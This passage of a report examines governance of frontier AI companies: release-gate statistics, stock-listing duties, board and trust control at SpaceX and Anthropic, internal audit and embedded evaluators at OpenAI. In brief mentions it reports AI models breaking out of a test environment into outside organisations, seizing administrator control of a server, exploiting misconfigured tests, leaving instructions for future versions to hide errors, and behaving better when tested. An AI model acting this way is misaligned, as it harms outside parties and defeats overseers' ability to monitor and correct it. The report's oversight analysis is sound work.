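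The second company is ten times safer, but after one year the directors of both could easily have a count of zero. The riskier company has a clean year about half the time, and three in a row about one time in eight. If directors start out thinking their company is equally likely to be the riskier or the safer one, a clean year should raise their confidence that it is the safer one to only about 65%.

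Suppose staff at each company make a serious packaging mistake in 1 release out of 100, or about seven a year. The companies differ in their gate, meaning the automated checks and approval that a release must pass before publication. The table uses the same invented numbers.

| Gate | Chance of a leak per release | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of mistakes; every release passes through it | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
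| Catches 99% of mistakes; every release passes through it | 1 in 10,000 | 7% |
| Catches 99% of mistakes; one release in ten skips it | About 1 in 900 | 54% |

The last row shows why directors should ask what share of releases went through the gate. A company with an excellent gate that lets 70 releases a year bypass it is slightly worse off than one that sends every release through a mediocre gate. The exceptions are also easy to forget because they tend to be urgent fixes, small tools or, as in Anthropic's case, a website that people don't think of as a release.

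The gate must also be tested, since staff can't tell by looking at it whether it catches 90% of mistakes or 99%. If engineers put 100 dummy secrets into practice packages, a 90% gate will miss about ten and a 99% gate about one. That test takes perhaps a few days, while counting real leaks would take years to reveal the same difference.

Directors can learn more from near misses than from leaks. At the invented companies, the gate stops six or seven serious mistakes a year, and each shows where the process is weak. In its August review, Anthropic found real examples in which models had taken advantage of misconfigured test environments without compromising anything outside them. A count of incidents would have included none of these. A falling number of near misses may mean that staff are making fewer mistakes or that the gate is catching fewer, so directors should read it alongside the results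 of the planted tests.

Directors should also ask how long a withdrawal takes, measured from publication until nobody can download the faulty version. A company that measures from when it discovers the error leaves out the time before discovery, which may be the longest part. A useful benchmark is the PyPI package that Mythos 5 published, which ran on 15 systems in the roughly one hour before the registry's own security systems automatically removed it. A company can practise withdrawals with a harmless package, and should assume that any secret is compromised as soon as it is public.

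The example assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely in every release, but real mistakes are neither. An error in a settings file will recur in every release until someone corrects it, and mistakes are more likely in a rushed week before a launch than in a quiet one. This is another reason to examine each near miss individually.

### The cost in speed

Having a second person check each release of routine software takes little time. At 15 minutes each, 700 releases a year would take 175 hours, or about one month of an engineer's time. The delay may matter more than the work, especially when a release fixes a security flaw and customers are exposed until it arrives. A company therefore needs a faster process for emergencies, in which a second person still checks the package and the company counts each use in the figures it gives the board.

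Slowing down training or testing can be expensive. According to its prospectus, Anthropic delayed pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) of a new frontier model for more than a month to better protect its model weights and other intellectual property from theft. It warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that an earlier version of the prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also acknowledged that new models might develop too quickly to leave enough time to evaluate and safeguard them.

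Overlapping releases put constant pressure on the people who run the release gates. Reviewers who are behind will be tempted to dismiss warnings, as some of Anthropic's did, and no single dismissal will look like a decision to accept more risk. Directors can't judge each warning, but they can ask how often staff override the gates and whether the rate rises before launches. If it does, they can move the launch date or pay for more reviewers.

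## Going public: SpaceX, Anthropic and what the rules require

When the directors of a private company postpone a launch, they have to explain the delay to a few large investors. At a listed company, the delay can also affect the next quarterly results and the share price. Two developers of frontier models came under that pressure in 2026. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, listed in June after buying his AI developer xAI, and Anthropic listed on November 19. OpenAI may follow in 2027.

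American law imposes duties on companies that sell shares to the public and on their directors and senior executives. Most of these duties concern the accounts, and they take effect in stages over more than a year.

### The calendar

The table applies the standard rules to Anthropic.

| Stage | What begins | Date for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The prospectus takes effect | The company, its directors and others are liable for material errors in it | About November 18, 2026 |
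| Listing | The audit committee needs at least one independent member; the company must report material cyber incidents within four business days | November 19, 2026 |
| 90 days after the prospectus takes effect | Most of the audit committee must be independent | Mid-February 2027 |
| First periodic report | The chief executive and finance chief certify the report | Probably by March 31, 2027 |
| First annual report | The company describes how its board oversees cybersecurity | By March 31, 2027 |
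| One year after the prospectus takes effect | The audit committee needs three members, all independent | Mid-November 2027 |
| Second annual report | Management assesses the financial controls, and the external auditor gives an opinion on them | About the end of February 2028 |

Anthropic's first periodic report will probably be its annual report, because the prospectus it amended on November 2 already gave third-quarter results, as The Tech Portal reported. SpaceX listed in June, so its first quarterly report was due in August.

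The earliest and strictest duty concerns the prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material error or omission in it without showing that anyone meant to mislead them. The company has almost no defence, but directors can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the prospectus was accurate.

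The SEC's audit committee rule applies to companies on every American exchange, including controlled companies. The committee must hire, pay and oversee the external auditor, and set up a channel for employees to complain anonymously about accounting. Nasdaq, where both SpaceX and Anthropic listed, doesn't require companies to have internal audit (the third line of defense), though the New York Stock Exchange does.

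The certifications come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In every quarterly and annual report, the chief executive and the finance chief certify that the report contains no material untruth and that they have evaluated the company's disclosure controls, the procedures that bring important information to executives in time for them to decide whether to publish it. For an AI company, these controls are the closest thing in the listing rules to an escalation rule, because news of a serious agent incident should reach executives through them. But the controls only have to inform the executives, and the security chief doesn't have to sign the certifications.

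The assessment of financial controls comes last, about 15 months after Anthropic's listing and perhaps 20 months after SpaceX's. Smaller firms that qualify as "emerging growth companies" can skip the auditor's opinion for up to five years, but Anthropic didn't tick the box for that status on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The assessment is expensive and thorough, but it covers financial reporting, so under Judge Engelmayer's reading in the SolarWinds case it wouldn't extend to the protection of model weights.

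These rules may change. In September 2025 the SEC stopped objecting to companies requiring shareholders to arbitrate their claims. The same month, President Trump called for reports every six months instead of every quarter, which would halve the number of certifications. Banking groups had already asked the SEC to withdraw the four-day incident reporting requirement.

### The gap in the cybersecurity rule

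One half of the cybersecurity rule that the SEC adopted in 2023 requires a listed company to report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay.

The rule defines an incident as an unauthorised event on or through a company's own systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. This covers only some of the ways AI companies can fail. A theft of model weights would count, and an accident could too. If Anthropic had already been listed in March 2026 and had judged the leak of Claude Code's source code to be material, it would probably have had to report it. OpenAI's agents also endangered their own company's systems when they took administrator control of its software server. But when Claude models broke into three other organisations,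 the danger was to those organisations, so the four-day deadline would probably not have applied. Investors could lose as much from either kind of failure.

The other half of the rule requires the company to describe each year how it manages cyber risk. If a board committee oversees this risk, the company must name the committee and explain how it learns of the risk. The company must also identify the managers responsible, describe their expertise, and say whether they report to the board. Finally, it must disclose whether it has a process for overseeing risks from outside suppliers.

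Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX's AI business over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times. If Anthropic trains or runs models on those machines, copies of its weights will be stored in a competitor's data centres and protected by the competitor's security staff.

This annual disclosure largely shows which committee is responsible and gives some information about the chief information security officer (CISO). A company can still comply without disclosing what the committee has the power to stop, whether the CISO ever meets directors alone, or who sets the CISO's pay.

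A company has to describe the board committee, the reporting process and the CISO's role in its annual report, but not in its prospectus. The form for an initial offering requires a discussion of the main risks, and many companies add a paragraph about the board's role in overseeing them. Investors who bought SpaceX shares in June 2026 might not see its first description of these arrangements until March 2027. Anthropic's investors put in $81.3 billion in November, about four months before its first is due.

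A company could voluntarily describe its security oversight in the prospectus, before it sells shares, but its lawyers have a reason to advise against it. An error in the prospectus can make the company liable even if the mistake was innocent. If the error appears only in the annual report, investors suing for fraud generally have to prove that the company knew about it or was reckless.

### SpaceX: one person with most of the votes

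SpaceX shows how little the board rules require when one person controls the votes. Musk held 85.1% of them before the offering, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Class B shares, which carry extra votes, elect a majority of the directors, and Musk holds most of the Class B votes. He also elects the remaining directors as long as he has a majority of all votes, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*.

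Fortune (2026) reported that only holders of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chair or director. In a letter, people who oversee large investment funds pointed out that, "as a mathematical matter", Musk could be fired only if he voted against himself. As a controlled company, SpaceX also need not have a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations.

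Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technology officer and chair. In the hypothetical case of the technology chief who wanted to postpone a security test, the CISO could appeal to the directors. At SpaceX, a CISO who disagreed with the technology chief would be appealing to a board he chairs. The CISO's main remaining recourse would be the audit committee, the only committee of independent directors that SpaceX must have. That committee's legal duties concern the accounts, and it also has to keep track of rocket, satellite, social network and AI businesses.

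xAI is a recent addition, and the way it operates was still changing when SpaceX filed. SpaceX warned investors about continuing "changes in personnel", restructurings and shared infrastructure in its AI business, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, complained about what the filing left out on xAI, including whether SpaceX had considered if the business was worth less than its books showed. That is an accounting complaint, but the reorganisations matter for operational risk too. People who run a control move to other teams, and it is easy for everyone to assume that someone else has taken it over.

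Shareholders also have fewer ways to find out afterwards how the board oversaw risk. Fortune reported that SpaceX used the SEC's new policy to require shareholders to settle their claims in arbitration, which is normally private. Most of what is publicly known about the boards of Blue Bell, SolarWinds and Boeing comes from court rulings. SpaceX is also incorporated in Texas, so the Delaware rulings on oversight don't bind the courts that would judge its directors. Texas lets a listed company set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its shares, that shareholders must own before they can sue on its behalf. At the offering's valuation of about $1.77 trillion, 3% would be more than $50 billion.

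Musk's control could help safety if he wanted it to. He could hold back a model for a year and no investor could remove him for it, but the board couldn't make him hold one back.

### Anthropic: the trust and the founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. The seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors.

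The trust is the older of the two. Anthropic set it up to give its directors some accountability to the public, which public benefit status alone doesn't provide. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the design as an ordinary public benefit corporation with a trust and a special class of shares added.

The trust is meant to have five members who have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy and no financial stake in the company. It chooses its own members. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. Anthropic has announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined the trust. According to Anthropic, trust-appointed directors became a majority of the board only when Vas Narasimhan joined the board.

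The prospectus doesn't give the trust the power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out. The trust can replace the four directors, who could then dismiss him, but this is a slow way to stop a particular model. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Foundation's committee can halt a release, but most of its members also sit on the company's board. None of Anthropic's trustees is a director, so they are better placed to judge the board but less involved in its decisions.

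The first of Anthropic's seven published draft prospectuses had no special share for the founders, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft added a single "Class F" share that carries 50.1% of the votes however many other shares exist. The founders hold it through a company in which each has one vote, so any four of the seven can decide how the share votes (Wise, *Anthropic IPO Live*, 2026). If they can't agree, it votes in proportion to everyone else's shares. A deadlock is unlikely with seven members but more likely once one has left, because the remaining six could split three against three.

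Anthropic justified its founders' control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In the same filing, it warned that its decisions might conflict with investors' financial interests and reduce the value of their shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The arrangement spreads power more widely than SpaceX's, because Dario Amodei needs three other founders to agree with him.

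But the founders have a financial interest. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million ordinary shares for each of them, including options. At the offering price of $83, each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens the financial motive but doesn't remove it, since a founder may care a lot about how much the charities receive.

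It is also unclear how far the trust could go against the founders' wishes. In the original design, very large majorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Under the new one, employees have a special class of shares with votes on limited matters, largely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The newsletter thezvi concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust is most secure when it agrees with the people it is supposed to check. But a power to overrule it also has a legitimate use, because trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise drift from the company's purpose with nobody able to correct them.

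The founders' share has no expiry date, but it disappears once most of the founders have left, and the trust then becomes the most powerful holder. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the board would divide into three groups with three-year terms, so an outsider who bought up the shares couldn't replace all the directors at one meeting. The newsletter thezvi doubts that this would protect safety, because it sees the trust as a body for good governance in general, not for AI safety. Bernanke's appointment fits that description, though handling a financial crisis may have taught him something useful about institutions that take on too much risk.

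The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) says public shareholders will have "zero voice" in how Anthropic is run. That is nearly right, because they can't elect a single director without the founders' support. They can still vote, sue over false statements and sell their shares, and selling may influence executives more than voting would.

### Anthropic's committees and its security chief

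Two of Anthropic's seven directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, work for the company. The other five are Narasimhan, Chris Liddell, Reed Hastings, Jay Kreps and Yasmin Razavi. Narasimhan and Liddell form the safety and risk committee. By November 2027 the audit committee will need at least three independent members, so the two committees will share a member unless each outside director sits on exactly one of them.

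Some overlap would be useful, because a director on both committees would notice if each was leaving a security problem to the other. Liddell, a former Microsoft finance chief, could plausibly do both jobs, though it would take more of his time.

A committee of two has practical weaknesses too. If the members disagree, nobody has a casting vote, and if one is travelling when an incident happens, the other has to act alone or wait. Neither made his career in AI or computer security. Narasimhan will know how a drug company makes a similar kind of decision, whether the evidence from a trial is good enough, but he would still need help to judge whether a test environment is properly sealed. A third member with technical knowledge, like Kolter or Christiano on OpenAI's committee, would help with these problems.

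Anthropic is a controlled company, so it can skip some independence rules. Reuters attributes this status to the trust's power over the board. The Legal 500 says Anthropic issued the founders' share just before the offering so that the exemptions would apply from the first day. Anthropic is using the exemptions to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance.

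That exemption matters because nominating committees commonly recommend who should sit on the other committees. Daniela Amodei is the company's president, chairs the board and oversees core operations. If her committee has the usual role, an executive who runs much of the daily work will have a say in which directors examine that work. By contrast, the FTC's order against Meta required independent directors to choose the members of the privacy committee. The trust limits the problem at Anthropic because it chooses four of the directors, but choosing directors is different from assigning them to committees. As lead independent director, Hastings would be the natural person to settle the assignments without Daniela Amodei.

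Anthropic's CISO is Vitaly Gudanets, who came from Netflix in 2025, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Observer reported that the chief technology officer, Rahul Patil, reported to Daniela Amodei. If Gudanets works for either of them, his ordinary reports would go to a board chaired by his boss or his boss's boss. He would then need a private session with the safety and risk committee more than most CISOs do, and would need the committee, not the president, to approve his pay and removal.

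Nasdaq's rules help only a little. Independent directors must meet regularly without executives, even at controlled companies, but they don't have to invite the CISO.

### Risk reports and the staff channel

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the May 2025 version, staff wrote a report on a new model's capabilities, and the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether the company could go ahead. Before going ahead, they had to share the report and the feedback on it with the board and the trust. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

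The trust therefore had a right to see the evidence but no vote on it. A trustee who found a report unconvincing could complain to the directors or eventually replace some of them. Access to the reports is still useful, because people have a reason to write more carefully when they know a disinterested reader will see their report, and because the trustees learn what kind of decisions their directors are accepting. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026 around regular risk reports, so it matters more who can reject one and send it back.

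In its 2025 policy, Anthropic also promised to let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the responsible scaling officer and to protect them from retaliation. Reports about the officer's own conduct would go to one or more directors. The officer had to update the board regularly on substantial breaches and overall trends.

Under this arrangement, reports went to the officer first unless they were about the officer. An engineer who believed that the chief executive had approved a model with inadequate safeguards would have to know that this counted as a complaint about the officer too, because the officer would have taken part in the decision. It would be simpler to let staff report to either the officer or a named director on the safety and risk committee.

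California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give employees who work on critical safety risks an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers and breaches of the law. The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to show it to that person. Failing to follow a published framework can violate SB 53, so some breaches of Anthropic's policy should reach its directors through this channel. The channel that Sarbanes-Oxley requires would not carry them, because it handles complaints about accounting.

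### Why the structure should come before the listing

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic's figures suggest that this authority may be tested. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it can afford to delay a model. But it must pay for computing whether or not a model is ready, and analysts will now ask about those bills every quarter.

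A rule is easier to defend if directors write it before that pressure starts. If the prospectus discloses the committee's right to block a release, investors buy the shares knowing about it. Introducing the right during a bad quarter looks like a sign of trouble, and executives can argue that the timing is wrong.

Founders can also secure voting control much more easily before a company goes public. The Legal 500, which gives a deal lawyer's view, advises them to write it into the charter before selling any shares to the public. Its example is Cloudflare, an internet company whose founders tried to add voting control seven years after listing and ended up in the Delaware Court of Chancery. Shareholders have also challenged a Meta plan to preserve Zuckerberg's control in the same court.

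The argument only partly applies to safety. Amending a Delaware company's certificate of incorporation normally takes the board's approval and a majority of the votes. At Anthropic, the founders and directors could together add a protection for the safety committee next year without any public shareholder's vote, and could remove it just as easily. A company like this could therefore still act after listing. But a protection written before the listing can require more than a majority to undo, which lets the people in control limit themselves while they still agree that it is a good idea.

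Settling the structure early also matters because the listing rules take effect late. Anthropic could release several generations of models before its first assessment of financial controls in early 2028. No stage in the calendar includes a test of release gates, agent monitoring or the protection of model weights, so a board cannot rely on the listing rules to improve them.

The prospectus also turns untested controls into a legal risk. A company might state in its prospectus that it runs its hacking tests without internet access. At Anthropic, that statement would have been false for months in 2026, and nobody there knew. Not knowing wouldn't protect the company from claims by investors who bought in the offering.

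The damages can be large. In Anthropic's offering, about 980 million shares were sold at $83. If such an error came to light and the shares fell to $70 while every buyer still held them, the loss would be $13 a share, or about $12.7 billion. A company can reduce the damages by showing that something else caused the fall.

In practice the threat is weaker. Since a 2023 Supreme Court ruling in a case against Slack, investors can bring this kind of claim only for shares they can trace to the offering. Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, so someone who bought on Nasdaq that afternoon would have trouble proving that their shares came from the offering rather than from an employee. Those who bought directly in the offering at $83 don't have this problem.

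Directors have a personal reason to test the controls first, because their defence is that they investigated reasonably. A director who asked internal audit to check the company's description of its test environments, and read the result, has a record to support that defence. The check would also have found the internet connection.

### The case for waiting

There is a serious case against fixing these arrangements early. Nobody has much experience governing companies like this, and the first attempt at a rule is often wrong. Anthropic has already rewritten its safety policy several times, and the agencies' definition of a control incident dates only from October 2026. A company that had put its 2023 safety rules into its certificate of incorporation would now be bound by requirements written for much weaker models. Flexibility was also useful to Anthropic during drafting, since it redesigned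 how the company is controlled between the first version and the last.

But this is mainly an argument about which rules to make hard to change. Technical thresholds, lists of approved tests and reporting forms should stay in documents that the committee can change at its next meeting. The power to stop a release, the CISO's right to meet privately with directors and the protection against dismissal don't depend on how capable the models are. These rules determine who can speak and who can decide, and the experience of Uber and Boeing is as relevant to them as that of any AI company.

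The objection that a young company can't afford the extra work is weaker for Anthropic, which had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments. A start-up with 40 staff and no model near the frontier would have a better case for waiting.

Others would argue that a listing brings its own discipline, and Anthropic's prospectus partly supports them. The company disclosed test failures and a delay in pre-training that it might otherwise have kept private. The SEC staff's review also seems to have made the company more careful. The Legal 500 compared the drafts and found that Anthropic had removed a claim to "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" and replaced a flattering measure of revenue per employee with one based on past results. The SEC's comments weren't yet public, so the review's influence is inferred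 from the edits.

The edits that The Legal 500 describes are about growth, which the SEC's staff knows how to check. Safety is harder to judge from a filing. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic's September draft gave about 80 of its 261 pages to risks, compared with about 38 of 277 for SpaceX. thezvi read the public version and thought it still played down the danger and treated existential risk only briefly. A filing can contain many pages of warnings and still tell a reader little about how the company handles those risks.

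Market discipline also works only if someone can act on what they learn. Before Meta's settlement with the states over harm to children, shareholders had tried for years to raise the subject at annual meetings and the company had pushed back, according to a Reuters story on Anthropic in The Straits Times. Meta was listed throughout, with audited accounts and certified reports, but its founder held most of the votes. SpaceX and Anthropic have gone public with the same kind of control.

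OpenAI can use its delay to adopt some of the discipline of a public company without the pressure of a listing. It could write the annual account of cyber oversight now, as if it were due, and have internal audit check every sentence. It could also run the committee's reporting rules for a year to see which incidents they miss. If it then lists in late 2027, its directors would sign a prospectus describing controls whose failures they had already seen and had fixed.

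## What auditors and outside assessors may see

No listing rule requires anyone to test an AI company's release gates or its monitoring of agents, so directors who want such a test have to arrange it with internal auditors or outsiders. Either can report only on what the company lets them examine, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made quite different choices about how much to show.

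### What internal auditors would test

Internal auditors report to the board, so they can criticise a safety test without answering to the executive who wants to launch the model. Schuett suggests that internal auditors at an AI developer check, among other things, that the tests cover every kind of danger and that staff follow the safety framework.

Auditors could test how well a model's early test results predict its later ones. If the predictions are poor, directors know not to rely on a pass. Auditors could also look for sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and hides what it can do. They could hire outsiders to attack the company's systems, and check whether engineers follow published standards for building secure software. That last check might have caught the gap that let Claude Code's source code leak a second time.

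Internal auditors could also take reports from employees. Schuett gives the example of an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and whom a research lead threatens to fire for saying so. The auditors don't work for the research lead, and because they work for the company, the engineer can show them confidential material without sending it outside. Schuett notes that this isn't a typical job for internal audit. Such a channel would have been useful at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute partly about their contacts with outsiders.

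Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort audits into three levels:

- Model-level audits examine how a model behaves, for example whether a test for dangerous abilities measures what it is supposed to.
- System-level audits examine what surrounds the model, such as access controls, logs, monitoring, incident response and the protection of the weights.
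- Governance-level audits examine who decides, including release gates, the power to override them and the path by which bad news reaches the board.

Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they go out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a company that audited one model a year would release about three more before the next audit. Access rules and lines of authority change more slowly, and auditors from other industries already know how to check them.

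Most of what went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 was at the system and governance levels. Even a perfect study of Claude's behaviour wouldn't have revealed that a supposedly sealed test environment had a live internet connection, and no test of OpenAI's models would have shown who had the authority to restart the hacking tests on July 7. Outside testers need checking as well. Gomez and colleagues list Irregular's cyber assessments among the outside evaluations that developers commission, and Irregular supplied the environment from which Claude models broke into three companies.

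### Few auditors, and few developers that use them

Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett proposes training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. Executives can also influence an audit team informally, even if it formally reports to the board. An audit chief who works with the executives every day, and may later want a job from one of them, might soften a finding without being asked.

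Audits also cause delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws that added weeks or months. He argues that the delay could also have been in the company's interest, and cites Alphabet, which lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weak, because Bard's error was about astronomy, and a safety audit might well have ignored it.

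Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team to deal with the skills shortage, with an employee as chief audit executive and outside specialists doing part of the work. The chief audit executive can give each specialist only the material the job needs, so that a whole consulting firm doesn't learn of a weakness in the company's defences. The specialists are also a little harder to capture, since they have other clients. But whoever hires them can decide not to hire them again, so the board should approve the choice.

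Schuett had seen no sign of internal audit at the frontier developers, and in December 2025 Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone was checking a developer's governance, its organisational controls or its compliance with its own safety framework. Stock market listings may lead developers to hire internal auditors who still don't check these things. Anthropic's management must assess its financial controls by early 2028, which is a good reason to hire internal auditors, but their first task would be the accounts. Schuett points out that internal audit has traditionally concentrated on finance. Even AI developers that belong to long-listed companies, such as Google DeepMind, could have experienced internal auditors at the parent company who have never examined a safety test. Directors should therefore ask whether there is an internal audit team and what it examined last year.

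### What governments ask for

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies find their own auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that refused its auditor access to information would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

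The accord is also loose about what counts as an audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as partnering with "independent external auditors or evaluators". An auditor normally checks a company against a standard that somebody else wrote, whereas an evaluator may investigate a single research question it has agreed on with the company. OpenAI counts its work with four research groups towards its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If such work is enough, a company can keep its promise without anyone auditing its internal controls as a whole.

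The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring internal audit. Under its eighth commitment, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, a developer must define and document who is responsible for assessing how well it identifies, reduces and monitors systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body, which oversees those risks. The developer decides whether employees or outsiders do the assessment and how the work is organised.

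Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Meta refused to sign in 2025 and must show compliance in other ways. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory whose board never received an assessment would therefore risk a fine, unlike a company that ignored the White House accord.

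California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It doesn't set a minimum, so a company could comply by describing a modest arrangement. But a developer is liable for breaking its published framework, which lets the state enforce voluntary promises made there, unlike those made in a speech or on social media. If a company wrote that outside assessors may read the same incident records as its own risk staff, it would break the law by refusing them access.

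### Why a test before release isn't enough

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly received a finished model shortly before its launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this misses the worst dangers. A model may do harm while the company is using it internally, long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, would gain work if this practice changed, but the Hugging Face attack supports the first two reasons. The attack happened during a test of unfinished work, in a place the monitors didn't cover.

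The third reason has some support too. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relayed a TechCrunch story, says earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models may act differently when they know someone is testing them. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions telling its future versions to hide errors from users. An evaluator who saw only the final model might see good behaviour and miss those instructions.

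Outside assessors learn more by reviewing a company's documents, but the company still chooses which documents they see. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger that AI systems will automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public evidence it used: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This was enough to judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent, but an assessor looking for problems the company hasn't noticed needs to search records that nobody has preselected.

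On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. At the end of that month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that the evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. This works like an audit, with the company's own claims as the standard. As in an audit, the evaluators may never examine a danger that the company has made no claim about.

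### What OpenAI's four assessors may do

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their inner workings.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models secretly work against their developers in training, tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would give them away | Six people for four months; two public reports |
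| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed | METR sets its priorities within that run; a second study, of the monitors, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | Six weeks from early December; no fee; a longer study planned for early 2027 |
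| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire publishes some of them |

The assessors can see much that outsiders normally can't, though each gets only what OpenAI thinks its study needs. OpenAI mentions saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents. Transluce will see the raw written reasoning of a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, along with transcripts of past training and test runs. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and promises to publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

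Apollo's access covers particular claims, models and periods. UA.News reported that, within that scope, OpenAI may withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it looks bad.

The rules on interviews are stricter. Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio. Apollo also can't publish anything it learns from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

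If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in March, Apollo would look for the gap in the monitoring records. If those records lay outside its agreed scope, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell the public so and explain that this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish the claim. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of a report when Apollo can't get the records.

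OpenAI can ask for redactions before publication. Apollo's terms don't allow redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious limit because the incidents of 2026 mostly happened during training and testing.

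In return, Transluce has unusual access to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The committee will receive Transluce's complete findings without redactions. Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. If that fails, Transluce can take a concern to the committee directly. Directors otherwise hear about alignment tests from the managers in charge of them. Transluce will give them a second account, and they will know more about unreleased models than the public does.

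### The criticism, and OpenAI's reply

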